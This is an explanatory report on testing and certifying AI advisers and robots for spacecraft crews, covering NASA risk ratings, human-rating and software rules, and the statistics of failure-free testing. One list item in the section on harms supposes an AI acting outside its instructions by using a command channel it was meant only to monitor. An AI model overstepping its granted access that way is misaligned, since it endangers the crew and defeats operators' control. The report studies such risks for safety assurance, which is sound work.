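# Safety Testing and Safeguards for AI Teammates in Spacecraft and Other Confined Crews

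## Why an AI system in a spacecraft crew is hard to test

An AI teammate is an AI system that works with a crew on shared tasks by advising, monitoring, conversing or acting, without a person having to operate it step by step. Space agencies and companies are developing such systems for astronauts, including software that helps find the cause of a fault, an assistant that gives medical guidance, and robots that fetch and stow cargo. The main users would be small crews, typically of four, on missions to the Moon and Mars. Before one of these systems flies, someone has to show that it makes the crew safer. This is hard to show because a crew would need the system most in situations that are rare, mostly unforeseen and impossible to stage in full on Earth.

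### What a crew loses with distance

People on the ground largely run the International Space Station (ISS). *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation (Vera, 2025), lists about 70 flight controllers in Houston across three daily shifts. They cover 22 specialities and have about 660 years of console experience between them. More than 30 engineers in a second room investigate faults. The controllers watch the telemetry, a stream of sensor readings that the astronauts typically do not see. They also follow the crew through procedures in real time and tell them when a result looks wrong.

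The test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 shows how useful that support can be. In *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 NASA talk, Wu reconstructs the approach to the station, during which five thrusters failed. After the third failure, the crew could no longer abort the docking. After the fourth, Butch Wilmore, who was flying by hand, could not fully control the vehicle. Controllers analysed the failures as they happened and planned for further ones. Test firings brought back four of the five thrusters, which restored the failure tolerance (the number of failures a system can suffer without a catastrophic result) that the capsule needed to continue.

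A rescue like that depends on a radio link with almost no delay. Between Earth and Mars, a signal can take up to 22 minutes one way, according to *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026), and contact can drop out for long periods. The exact pattern depends on the trajectory (Chappell, Chai and Rucker, *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay*, 2024). *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical exchange in which the data takes about 20 minutes to reach Earth, the experts spend 15 minutes on the problem, and the answer takes 20 minutes to come back. The crew would be acting on advice up to an hour out of date.

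A Mars crew also loses other forms of support. According to Vera, the mission would last about three years, with no resupply in transit. Three or four weeks after departure, returning home would already take about a year.

Training cannot close the gap. Wu reports that station crews now train ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, a three-year mission would require thirty years of training, but Wu reports that flight operations experts would cap Mars training at two. A few very experienced people also cannot replace many specialists. Buckland and colleagues quote a NASA training expert who observes that four people with 25 years of experience each cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten different consoles, although both groups have 100 years in total. Wernher von Braun, who modelled his Mars expedition on Antarctic explorers, wanted a crew of at least 70.

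### How often something goes wrong

Vera's slides list 362 anomalies on the Apollo flights, none of which lasted two weeks. Of these, 35 were significant, or about three a mission. For the ISS, the slides also list 33 vehicle incidents that required urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year, and 660 Class 2 alarms, about 29 a year. A Class 2 alarm means that the crew or the ground must act at once to prevent injury, death or damage to the station.

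If urgent incidents arrive independently at 1.7 a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.14), or roughly 13 percent. Consistent with this, *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021) puts the likelihood of a high-consequence problem of uncertain origin above 10 percent in a 30-day mission. Over three years, the expected number of urgent incidents is about five, and the chance of none is below 1 percent. The rate could be higher on a new ship, since the station had three or four such incidents a year in its early "burn-in" phase, and the counts leave out spacewalks. But a Mars ship would be smaller than the station and might have fewer incidents, so five is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

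NASA tracks this danger as a formal risk. For many years NASA called it the risk of inadequate human-systems integration architecture, or HSIA risk. The "architecture" is the whole arrangement of crew, ground experts, data and machines that keeps a mission running. The risk is that a crew cannot respond adequately to an unforeseen critical malfunction or cannot carry out a safety-critical procedure. In the paper that accompanies their slides, Buckland and colleagues write that the crew may not be able to keep the vehicle alive. NASA's page on the risk, last updated in September 2025, describes the same concern under its current name, *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*.

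A NASA board scores each such risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for consequence, separately for each type of mission. These were the HSIA operational ratings that Buckland and colleagues presented in 2022:

| Mission type | Duration | Likelihood × consequence | NASA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | up to 1 year | 5 × 2 | Accepted |
| Lunar orbit | up to 1 year | 5 × 2 | Requires mitigation or refined standards |
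| Lunar orbit and surface | up to 1 year | 5 × 3 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, preparatory | under 1 year | 5 × 4 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, planetary | 730–1,224 days | 5 × 5 | Requires mitigation |

The likelihood is 5 in every row because malfunctions are about as likely on a short flight near Earth as anywhere else. Distance affects whether anyone can help. Flight records support the likelihood score well, but the consequence score depends much more on judgement. Gore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had systematically measured how crews perform when they have less ground support. A later NASA literature review, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, still found few studies of problem-solving at the longest Mars delays.

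### The jobs on offer

When something breaks on a spacecraft, someone has to detect the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out the repair. Experts on the ground do most of the first three steps today, so fault diagnosis is the most obvious job for an onboard AI. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming* proposes an agent that chooses the next observation when the cause of an alarm is unclear. The agent might consult telemetry, ask an astronaut to check something or send a robot to look. It then revises its list of possible causes and passes the evidence to the crew, who authorise any repair.

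Medical advice is the second job under development. NASA and Google have built a Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant that takes speech, text and images. According to AIwire (2025), it offers triage, step-by-step guidance and treatment checklists when contact with Earth is slow or lost. The partners now want to put it in a robot that would organise tools, move cargo, and help with measuring vital signs or simple ultrasound scans, as Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026) reports. Dagens PS's *Google och NASA utvecklar robotläkare för rymden*, which relays a report in The Register, describes how the robot could help treat an astronaut with a kidney stone. The robot would fetch and prepare the ultrasound machine, and the medical officer would examine the images and decide on treatment. In early laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag in 85 percent of attempts.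 No finished unit has approval for flight.

Robots also appeal to NASA because routine chores take up hours the crew could spend on science. Ground teams now do most of the planning, but software aboard could also rearrange the day's schedule when a repair overruns. The last role is conversation and companionship, and astronauts have already flown with talking assistants.

An AI system's authority matters more for safety than its job. In an advisory role, the AI recommends and a person decides and acts, while in an acting role the AI can issue commands or move hardware itself. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical system that proposes new environmental control settings and shows its reasoning. The system's role is advisory if an astronaut reads the proposal and enters the new settings, but acting if the software enters them.

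The boundary is less firm in practice than on paper. A robot that crosses the cabin only to look at a pipe is gathering information, but it is also a machine moving through a small room with people in it. Time pressure also makes the boundary less clear. An astronaut who has three minutes, one recommendation on a screen and no view of the raw data is formally the decision-maker, but has little basis for a decision.

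### How it could do harm

An AI teammate could hurt a crew in several ways, and they call for quite different tests.

- It could give wrong advice, such as the wrong cause for a pressure drop or the wrong dose of a drug, and a crew member could follow it.
- In an acting role it could do the wrong thing directly: close a valve that should stay open, or swing a robot arm into someone.
- The crew could come to lean on it too much. Over-reliance means following an automated system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or ceasing to check it. Skills fade along with the checking, so that after two years the crew may no longer manage the task unaided.
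- It could damage relations or privacy. A system that listens in a cabin of four will pick up medical complaints and quarrels, and the crew may wonder who on Earth reads the logs.
- It could act outside its instructions, for instance by using a command channel that its operators meant it only to monitor. The system may be perfectly competent when it does this, which is why a test of skill would not catch it.
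- The crew could lose it, through radiation damage, a bad update or an intruder who tampers with it, possibly in the middle of the emergency for which they were counting on it.

Even a system that works as designed can make people's work harder. Wu cites earlier research in which, when designers had not thought through how people and machine would work together, automation increased the workload and complexity of people's tasks, especially in abnormal situations.

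### What confinement changes

Most of these harms exist in hospitals and cockpits as well. But a doctor on the ground who distrusts a piece of software can ask a colleague, switch to another product or send the patient elsewhere. A crew on the way to Mars can do none of this in time. Crews in low Earth orbit can be evacuated. Truman Project's *The High Ground* notes that NASA recently ended a station mission early and brought a crew home over a medical concern. After the first weeks of a Mars flight, evacuation is no longer possible, and the crew has only the hardware they launched with. Ground engineers could still study the AI's logs and send corrections. Vera's plan leaves everything that is not urgent to Earth, so the decisions made on board are the urgent ones, for which outside review would come too late.

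A single fault can also affect the whole crew, because they share one atmosphere and one power supply. If all four consult the same model, a crewmate's second opinion may repeat the model's error, so having several people check a decision provides less protection than it appears to.

Other isolated places share some of these conditions. Buckland and colleagues compare spaceflight with submarines, Antarctic stations in winter, oil rigs and Everest expeditions, and conclude that wherever outside help is far away, the ability to deal with a breakdown must exist on site. A submarine also seals its crew in with their air supply, but its crew of around 150 can include specialists. A polar station in winter may wait months for an aircraft, though its staff can usually telephone a doctor. Evidence from either setting can inform a spacecraft case where the conditions match, but its relevance must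 be argued for where they differ.

### What a test has to show

Leaving the AI behind also carries risk. The HSIA ratings cover crews who face an emergency without enough help, and NASA scores that risk for Mars at the top of both scales. The ratings don't show that AI is the remedy. Buckland and colleagues list "Artificial Intelligence will address anomalies" as one of four mistaken assumptions, along with the assumptions that better engineering, delayed advice from Earth, or more training will be enough. They think a mission needs progress on all four. Gore and colleagues went further, writing that AI could assist but would not do the actual problem-solving. Both judgments predate the current generation of models and neither is backed by a reported test, so they are weak evidence of what a system could do now. In a 2025 talk, Wu described a system that can solve unanticipated, novel problems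 as the hardest piece still missing.

A fair test compares a crew that has the AI with the same crew without it, using good displays, written procedures and hour-old advice. An assistant that is right 95 times in 100 could still make a crew worse off if its five errors fall on cases the crew would have got right alone, so the test has to include people as well as software.

Testing also requires emergencies, and real ones are scarce. Apollo and the ISS together provide fewer than 70 urgent cases, all on vehicles that will not go to Mars, and some of the best documented may be in a language model's training data, along with their solutions. Researchers can also invent emergencies. Wu cites criteria for making them realistic: the fault affects a critical system, its cause is not immediately clear, time is short and the early information is imperfect. Crews can then face these scenarios in an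 analog mission, a simulated space mission on Earth with a crew living in isolation. NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at Johnson Space Center, houses crews of four for 45 days. That is long enough to observe teamwork under confinement, but it is a small fraction of a three-year Mars mission, and the crew knows that help is just outside.

Testers must also specify exactly what they are testing. A result applies to the flight configuration, meaning the exact model, compression, prompts, tools, data and hardware that will fly. A version compressed to run on a small onboard computer may behave differently from the one that did well in a data centre. The result also applies only within the operating limits, which are the tasks, conditions and permissions that the tests covered and an authority approved. Testers must pair ability tests with conduct tests, which examine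 what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

Space agencies certify a space system as safe enough to carry people through a process called human rating, which was developed around hardware and conventional software. A language model can give a dangerous answer even when every component works, and a second identical copy may well repeat it. Engineers can contain part of the problem with run-time assurance, in which an independent, simpler and verified monitor checks a complex system's outputs and takes over or blocks them when they reach a limit. This suits commands with a known safe range, such as cabin pressure. It helps much less with a diagnosis, because no one can specify in advance a limit that a wrong diagnosis would cross. Approval would therefore have to rest on a safety case, a structured argument that uses several kinds of evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe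 for a stated use and setting.

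## What current spacecraft safety rules require

A spacecraft must meet NASA's written safety requirements before NASA flies people on it, and an AI teammate that could affect the crew's safety would fall under them. These requirements come from accidents and engineering judgement. When the Expedition 6 crew returned from the ISS, for example, a system failure put their Soyuz capsule on a backup ballistic descent. The capsule landed short of its target, and the crew had to fend for themselves because rescuers did not know exactly where it was. Engineers later added a locator to the Soyuz, and it worked when another capsule made a ballistic descent on Expedition 15. NASA (2023) cites this history to explain why its human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, requires a spacecraft to provide its location to recovery forces after landing.

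A rule with that kind of history is good evidence about a failure engineers have already seen, but weaker evidence about machines that have hardly flown. The requirements are also older than the standard's 2023 date suggests. They came unchanged from an earlier directive, and NASA deferred many of its own experts' comments to a later revision.

These rules go with the directive that governs the Orion capsule and its rocket. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out a closely related version for landers, surface habitats and other craft that take crews beyond low Earth orbit. Neither set of rules applies to a company that flies its own customers on its own ship. Bayt also leaves the detailed requirements for Mars ships until planning is further along, so the rules are least complete for Mars missions, where the case for an AI teammate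 is strongest.

### From hazard to certificate

Human rating starts by identifying the ways a crew could die. NASA calls an event catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables someone aboard, or destroys a major part of the ship in a way that could do so. For example, carbon dioxide builds up in a sealed cabin unless equipment removes it, so engineers work out what could stop the removal, how long the crew would then have, and what would control each cause. They also estimate the probability of losing the crew over the whole mission and compare it with a limit. NASA does not accept an estimate within the limit as proof of safety, because the calculation rests on assumptions.

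The ship must then tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, so a single broken scrubber (the unit that removes carbon dioxide) must not be able to kill the crew. Designers can add a second scrubber of the same type, or a backup that works differently, such as canisters that absorb the gas chemically. NASA warns that unforeseen conditions that disable the first unit may also disable an identical backup. Breathing masks and fire extinguishers do not count as backups because they only limit a disaster that has already begun. For parts that cannot have a backup, such as the hull, engineers must show generous margins. Bayt gives a safety factor of 1.4 as an example.

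Software needs separate treatment because copies of a program share its faults. Bayt describes the most insidious case, in which the same program on several computers meets the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero. The computers normally outvote a faulty unit, but here every unit has the fault. A programme has three options:

- It can provide another way to do the job, possibly with different software. Bayt prefers this wherever possible.
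- It can restore the software before the hazard takes effect, if there is time.
- It can accept the risk and justify that decision in writing.

Engineers analyse possible human errors in every phase of the mission. The spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after a part has failed.

All this produces a file of 23 items that NASA examines over five reviews. The file includes usability trials with people, software tests with deliberately injected faults, and the results of test flights. NASA's Associate Administrator then certifies a deep-space design for a stated class of missions. Before each flight, managers check that the ship and the mission are still covered by that certification. If a change increases the risk to the crew, they must update the affected parts of the file and ask for certification again.

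### Control, abort and confirmation

Under both sets of rules, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the ship wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort (a forced early return to Earth). The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. For steering, NASA adds that choosing from a menu of options offered by the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. That clause covers only the flight path, but the same concern applies to a crew that can choose only among an AI's suggestions.

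NASA requires spacecraft to be able to act without people in some situations. During a launch from Earth, the system must start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because a person would be too slow. The crew and the ground must also be able to start one, since they will probably have more data than the system. On the Moon, the spacecraft must be able to complete its ascent without the crew's help or a radio link.

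On the way to the Moon and in lunar orbit, the ship must be able to abort and bring the crew home without help from Earth. Bayt allows a programme to count an early return by normal means as part of its failure tolerance. If a hazard develops slowly and a return ship is present, the control for that hazard may not need to be independent of Earth. A Mars crew loses both allowances once a quick return is impossible, so it depends more on whatever diagnoses and repairs faults aboard.

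NASA's most specific rules for how crews interact with automation are in *10.0 Crew Interfaces* (2025), a chapter of its human-systems standard, NASA-STD-3001. Under requirement [V2 10080], the system must get an operator's confirmation before it completes a critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. NASA defines an operator as a human, so if an AI in an acting role proposed to vent a tank, a person would have to confirm. The requirement is meant to prevent accidental commands, and confirmation is less likely to stop deliberate mistakes. An astronaut who sends the wrong command because an AI adviser recommended it will probably confirm it too.

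The same chapter has clauses for decision aids, systems that help a person choose what to do. The crew decides when to use a decision aid. The aid must explain its recommendations and their consequences, and it must notify the operator when a problem is beyond its capabilities. NASA also warns that more automation can weaken the crew's skills and situational awareness, and it rules out automation that controls so much that people cannot take over when it fails. These clauses do not apply when a hazard develops too fast for a person to intervene.

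### What the software standards cover

NASA's software engineering requirements classify software mainly by its purpose (NASA, 2022). Software for human-rated spacecraft is Class A, and software for other spacecraft is Class B. Class C includes mission support software, and Classes D to F range from research software to office systems. A project can contain several classes. NASA records separately whether software is safety-critical, so software in a low class can still be safety-critical. The human-rating standard has its own definition of critical software, which covers any software whose behaviour or performance could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort.

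The software's class and criticality affect how much checking it gets. NASA also requires independent verification and validation for its top category of projects and some in the next. A separate facility does this work with its own funding, according to a guide to NASA's software handbook (NASA, 2026). The Chief Health and Medical Officer must approve any adjustment of the requirements for software with medical implications.

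These rules can apply to a language model that NASA buys as well as to code that NASA writes, although the contract determines which engineering requirements the supplier must meet. Some of the paperwork is poorly suited to language models. For each major Class A system, NASA records the main programming languages and the size in thousands of lines of source code. For a language model, those entries would describe the small program that runs it but omit the billions of learned numbers, called weights, that determine its answers.

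NASA's two main software documents date from 2022, before language models came into wide use. The engineering requirements took effect in March, and NASA approved its *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) in September. NASA's *SWE-022* requires project managers to plan and carry out their assurance and safety work according to that standard. NASA's software engineering handbook has two topics on AI, one about software engineering and one about assurance. But the handbook is only reference material for a deep-space programme, which doesn't have to adopt it or propose an alternative.

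The engineering requirements and NASA-STD-3001 have more force. Bayt lets a programme either adopt them or propose an alternative that fully meets their intent, subject to approval by NASA's independent technical authorities. A programme could use the second option to agree special requirements for a language model, but the result would depend heavily on who was negotiating and what they knew about AI.

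NASA's newest advice, a May 2026 guide, sets out safeguards for engineers who use AI to draft plans or analyse test data. Qualified people must review the output, and projects must keep a record of versions and reviewers. Similar safeguards would help with an AI teammate, but the guide sets no tests for a model that advises astronauts. NASA is planning the next revision of its engineering requirements, and the current version expires in March 2027.

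The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common standards for European space projects, has a handbook on machine learning. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the handbook covers the engineering and assurance of learned components, including "safety cages", which keep a component's outputs within set limits. The handbook does not yet cover large language models, though it anticipates updates for generative AI. Until then, a team with a language-model adviser would have to adapt guidance that applies directly to other systems, such as a neural network that recognises a docking port.

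### A language model that recommends life-support procedures

Suppose a language model reads the cabin telemetry and recommends life-support procedures. A sensor drifts, so carbon dioxide appears to be rising even though the scrubber is working. The model misdiagnoses a scrubber failure and recommends shutting the scrubber down. An astronaut reads the recommendation and enters the commands.

The table shows how the main clauses apply to this model. Clause numbers beginning with 4 are from the human-rating standard, and those beginning with V2 are from NASA-STD-3001.

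| Clause | Requirement | Fit with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.9 | Vital functions work without Earth | Clean: if survival depends on the model, it must run aboard |
| V2 10080 | An operator confirms critical commands | Clean: the control software asks before it shuts the scrubber down |
| V2 10163 | Automation records its data for crew and ground | Clean: the ship keeps the model's inputs and answers |
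| V2 10165 | The crew can safely shut automation down | Clean: the crew can switch the model off |
| V2 10130 | Other sources exist if the information system fails | Clean: the crew has printed emergency procedures |
| 4.3.1 | One failure cannot cause a catastrophe | Needs interpretation: is a wrong answer a failure, and what counts as a backup? |
| 4.3.5 | The ship can mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software | Needs interpretation: nothing marks the answer as wrong |
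| 4.4.2 | The crew can override automation | Needs interpretation: rejecting advice helps only if the crew has a sound alternative |
| V2 10170 | A decision aid explains its advice | Needs interpretation: a convincing explanation may be false |
| V2 10171 | A decision aid gives notice when a problem is beyond it | Needs interpretation: the model has no clear boundary |
| None | Limits on invented facts | No counterpart |
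| None | Tests of whether the model stays within its instructions | No counterpart |

The current rules that readily apply to an AI teammate mostly concern the equipment around the model. Engineers can test an off switch or a confirmation prompt without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

Failure tolerance is harder to achieve because the language model here can run normally while giving a fluent wrong answer, whereas the programs in Bayt's examples fail visibly, by overrunning their time or attempting an impossible calculation. Neither a second copy nor a restart would help much, because the weights would be the same. The programme needs a different source of information, such as a handheld gas sensor or a conventional diagnostic program. A language model from another company would be only a partial substitute, because the two models may have been trained on much of the same text.

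The explanation clause has a similar weakness. A conventional diagnostic program can display the rule that led to its conclusion, but a language model generates its explanation as more text, which may not reflect what produced the recommendation. The model could satisfy the wording of V2 10170 and still mislead the crew. NASA's stated purpose is to help people make an informed decision and judge how far to trust the system, so a more useful test would measure whether the explanations help astronauts reject bad advice.

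V2 10171 is easy to apply to a program with a fixed list of faults, because the program can report when it finds no match. A language model, however, will attempt almost any question. Developers can train the model to decline unfamiliar cases or add a detector for them, but both methods will sometimes miss, and the clause doesn't set an acceptable miss rate.

Certification also depends on the ship staying in its approved condition. Engineers can often trace a change in conventional software to particular functions and retest those. New weights can alter a model's answers on any subject, so engineers may have to retest the whole model. Compressing a model before launch raises the same problem. Deng and colleagues argue that the onboard model should be a fixed, version-controlled file whose behaviour stays close to that of the full model tested on the ground.

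Deng and colleagues measure how close the two models are by comparing the probabilities each assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. If its average is K, the average difference between the two sets of probabilities (the total-variation distance) is at most √(K/2), which is 0.1 when K = 0.02. At that limit, if the models' choices were matched as closely as possible, they would differ on one token in ten on average. A single changed token could turn "open" into "close", so a small average does not guarantee a safe procedure. The limit applies only to the reference text and may not hold for answers the model writes itself. Deng and colleagues set no pass mark and ran their tests on general benchmarks, so a mission would have to add its own threshold and life-support tests.

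Other properties of a learned system have no equivalent in the clauses. For example, engineers can load a strut to 1.4 times its expected force, but they have no way to scale the difficulty of a model's questions by a set factor. Bayt requires programmes to turn the limit on crew loss into numerical reliability targets for hardware, but that clause does not cover software, so it sets no numerical limit on how often an AI adviser may be wrong.

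Safety Critical Labs' *AI Requirements Framework* (2026), which has a NASA-affiliated author but is not NASA policy, lists nine areas as missing from existing software engineering standards. They include invented answers, unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks and how data is split between training and testing. The list also includes explanations and human-AI teaming, but NASA-STD-3001 partly addresses these as crew interface matters, so the gap is smaller than it appears from the software standards alone.

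### Does an adviser escape the strictest rules?

A developer could argue that a model that only gives advice does not need such strict treatment, because it opens no valves and the astronaut can reject its recommendation, much as a pilot can depart from a printed checklist. NASA does give people this kind of credit, noting that the crew improves the system's performance in many scenarios. On this view, the model belongs with mission support software in Class C or lower.

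NASA's definition of critical software, however, suggests that software can be critical even if it only advises the crew. The definition depends on what the software's behaviour could lead to, and it has no exception for software that affects the hardware through a person. It explicitly includes ground-control software, even though that software often affects the ship through people on the ground. NASA also counts erroneous outputs as hazardous behaviour, and an erroneous recommendation to shut down the only working scrubber could lead to a catastrophe.

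The clauses on human error would not make up for treating the model as non-critical. NASA defines human error as an action the person did not intend or desire, or a failure to carry out a prescribed action correctly. On a plain reading, an astronaut who follows bad advice exactly has done neither. The mistake could then fall outside both the software analysis and the human-error analysis.

The developer's argument also depends on the crew recognising bad advice. But astronauts who need the model because they cannot diagnose a fault without Houston may not notice when its diagnosis is wrong. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one; for example, an astronaut can go and see whether a valve is stuck. The programme would still have to show that crews can catch bad advice in each type of procedure, allowing for people's tendency to over-rely on automation.

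An AI adviser that suggests where to stow food deserves lighter safety requirements because it is unlikely to endanger anyone. Even the life-support adviser might qualify if the crew had hours to act and a separate gas sensor, and if the control software blocked any command to shut down the last working scrubber. The programme would then need evidence that the sensor and control software work, because the crew's safety would depend on them. Without those protections, the same model could lead to a catastrophe and would count as critical software, even if an astronaut entered every command.

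## How much failure-free testing can prove

NASA's rules set no numerical limit on how often an AI adviser may be wrong, so a programme that treats the adviser as critical software must choose a limit and show that the adviser meets it. The most direct method is to ask the flight configuration many realistic questions and count the dangerous answers. An adviser fit to fly should give almost none, so testers will usually have to reason from a count of zero.

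### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that the adviser answers one question dangerously. If the trials are independent and p is the same in all of them, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Testers can therefore look for the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. It is 1 percent after 300 clean trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

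The 95 percent means that if the adviser's true failure rate were above 3/n, testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. To estimate the probability that the rate is below 3/n, they would also need to consider how plausible different rates were before the test.

### A thousand-day mission

Suppose a crew consults an assistant 10 times a day for 1,000 days, or 10,000 times, and the programme wants the chance of any dangerous answer to stay below 10 percent. If each consultation independently has a probability p of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 0.1 gives p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10,000), so the rate per consultation must be below about 1.05 in 100,000. To show that at 95 percent confidence, testers need ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 284,000, trials without a failure.

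With these two targets, the test always needs about 28 times as many trials as the mission has consultations, because the ratio of ln(0.05) to ln(0.9) is 28.4. To show that the chance of a dangerous answer during the mission is below 1 percent, the programme would need about 3 million trials.

A crew that checks the assistant's answers can reduce the number of failure-free trials needed. If the crew independently caught nine in ten dangerous answers, the assistant could give ten times as many without more getting past the crew, and about 28,400 failure-free trials would be enough.

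An assistant that only just meets the limit has a 95 percent chance of failing the longer test by giving at least one dangerous answer in 284,000 trials. Even an assistant ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If one dangerous answer appears and the developers don't change the system, they need about 450,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

### Why the lowest rates are out of reach

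Targets for aircraft software are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

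Debugging does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed its first few bugs. They calculated that if it kept improving at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is more feasible when a system rarely receives an input in use but testers can run it quickly. If the system makes one decision a day and a trial takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. A crew's assistant also rarely receives an input, and the target in the example is much looser. Ten copies of it, each taking ten seconds per question, could get through 284,000 questions in about three days.

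But someone also has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing them. At five minutes an answer, judging them would take one full-time expert about 12 years. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it missed one dangerous answer in five, the test would need about 355,000 trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. For an assessor with no useful prior beliefs, the chance that a program will run for a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). So an assistant that has completed one simulated mission safely, meaning without a dangerous answer, has an even chance of completing a second safely. After nine safe missions, or 90,000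 consultations, the chance of a safe tenth is 90 percent. This takes fewer trials than the 284,000 because the 90 percent figure averages over all the failure rates the assistant might have, while the 3/n bound requires 95 percent confidence that the rate is within the limit.

By the same formula, a system must first run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion without one. Such low failure rates matter in aviation because, as Littlewood and Strigini calculate, even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They concluded that other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and a developer's past record, could support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but nothing near this level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general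 safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing a 20 percent improvement, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the failure-free test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

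Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, objected on a mailing list that the fleet of 100 was arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would complete a 400-year test from the RAND report in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation concerns what a company can show before it puts large numbers of cars on the road. Jones's approach is even less help to a Mars programme, which would have at most a handful of ships and could not wait for a fleet to build up a record.

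### What the count assumes

Test questions are rarely independent. If testers write 1,000 scenarios and reword each one 284 times, a model that handles one wording will probably handle most of the others. In the worst case, they have only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, or 30 dangerous answers per mission. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models this kind of doubt about independence for a safety monitor in a car. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the worst-case confidence that testers could justify rose at first, then fell towards zero, because even an unreliable monitor can have a very long run without failures during a long spell of easy conditions.

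Dependence is much less of a problem for the mission side of the calculation. No matter how the dangerous answers cluster, the chance of getting at least one during 10,000 consultations cannot exceed 10,000 × p, which is 10.5 percent at the limit.

The test questions must also match those the crew will ask. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. At the space station's rate, a mission of this length would have about five urgent incidents. If the crew consulted the assistant twice in each, emergencies would account for ten of the 10,000 consultations. An assistant that answered every routine question safely but 5 percent of emergency questions dangerously would pass any number of routine tests, yet it would have a 40 percent chance of giving the crew at least one dangerous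 answer during the mission.

A test in the right proportions would include 284 emergency questions. Apollo and the ISS supply only 68 urgent cases, so testers would have to invent most of the questions. If the AI answered all 68 safely, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers in emergencies would still be about 4.3 percent, which allows up to a 36 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer over the ten emergency consultations.

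The weak point in the reduction to 28,400 trials is the assumption that the crew's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. Software engineers once hoped for similar independence between separately written versions of a program. If three teams each write a version and the computer takes a majority vote, the vote fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, that would happen about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

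Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same could be true of an astronaut and an assistant facing an unfamiliar fault. If the crew caught only three in ten of the dangerous answers the assistant gave, the test would need about 199,000 trials.

Trainers could measure the catch rate by planting errors in the assistant's advice. A crew that caught all 29 of 29 planted errors would support the figure of nine in ten at 95 percent confidence. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones. The result would also hold only while the crew kept checking, and experiments have measured how readily people come to over-rely on automation.

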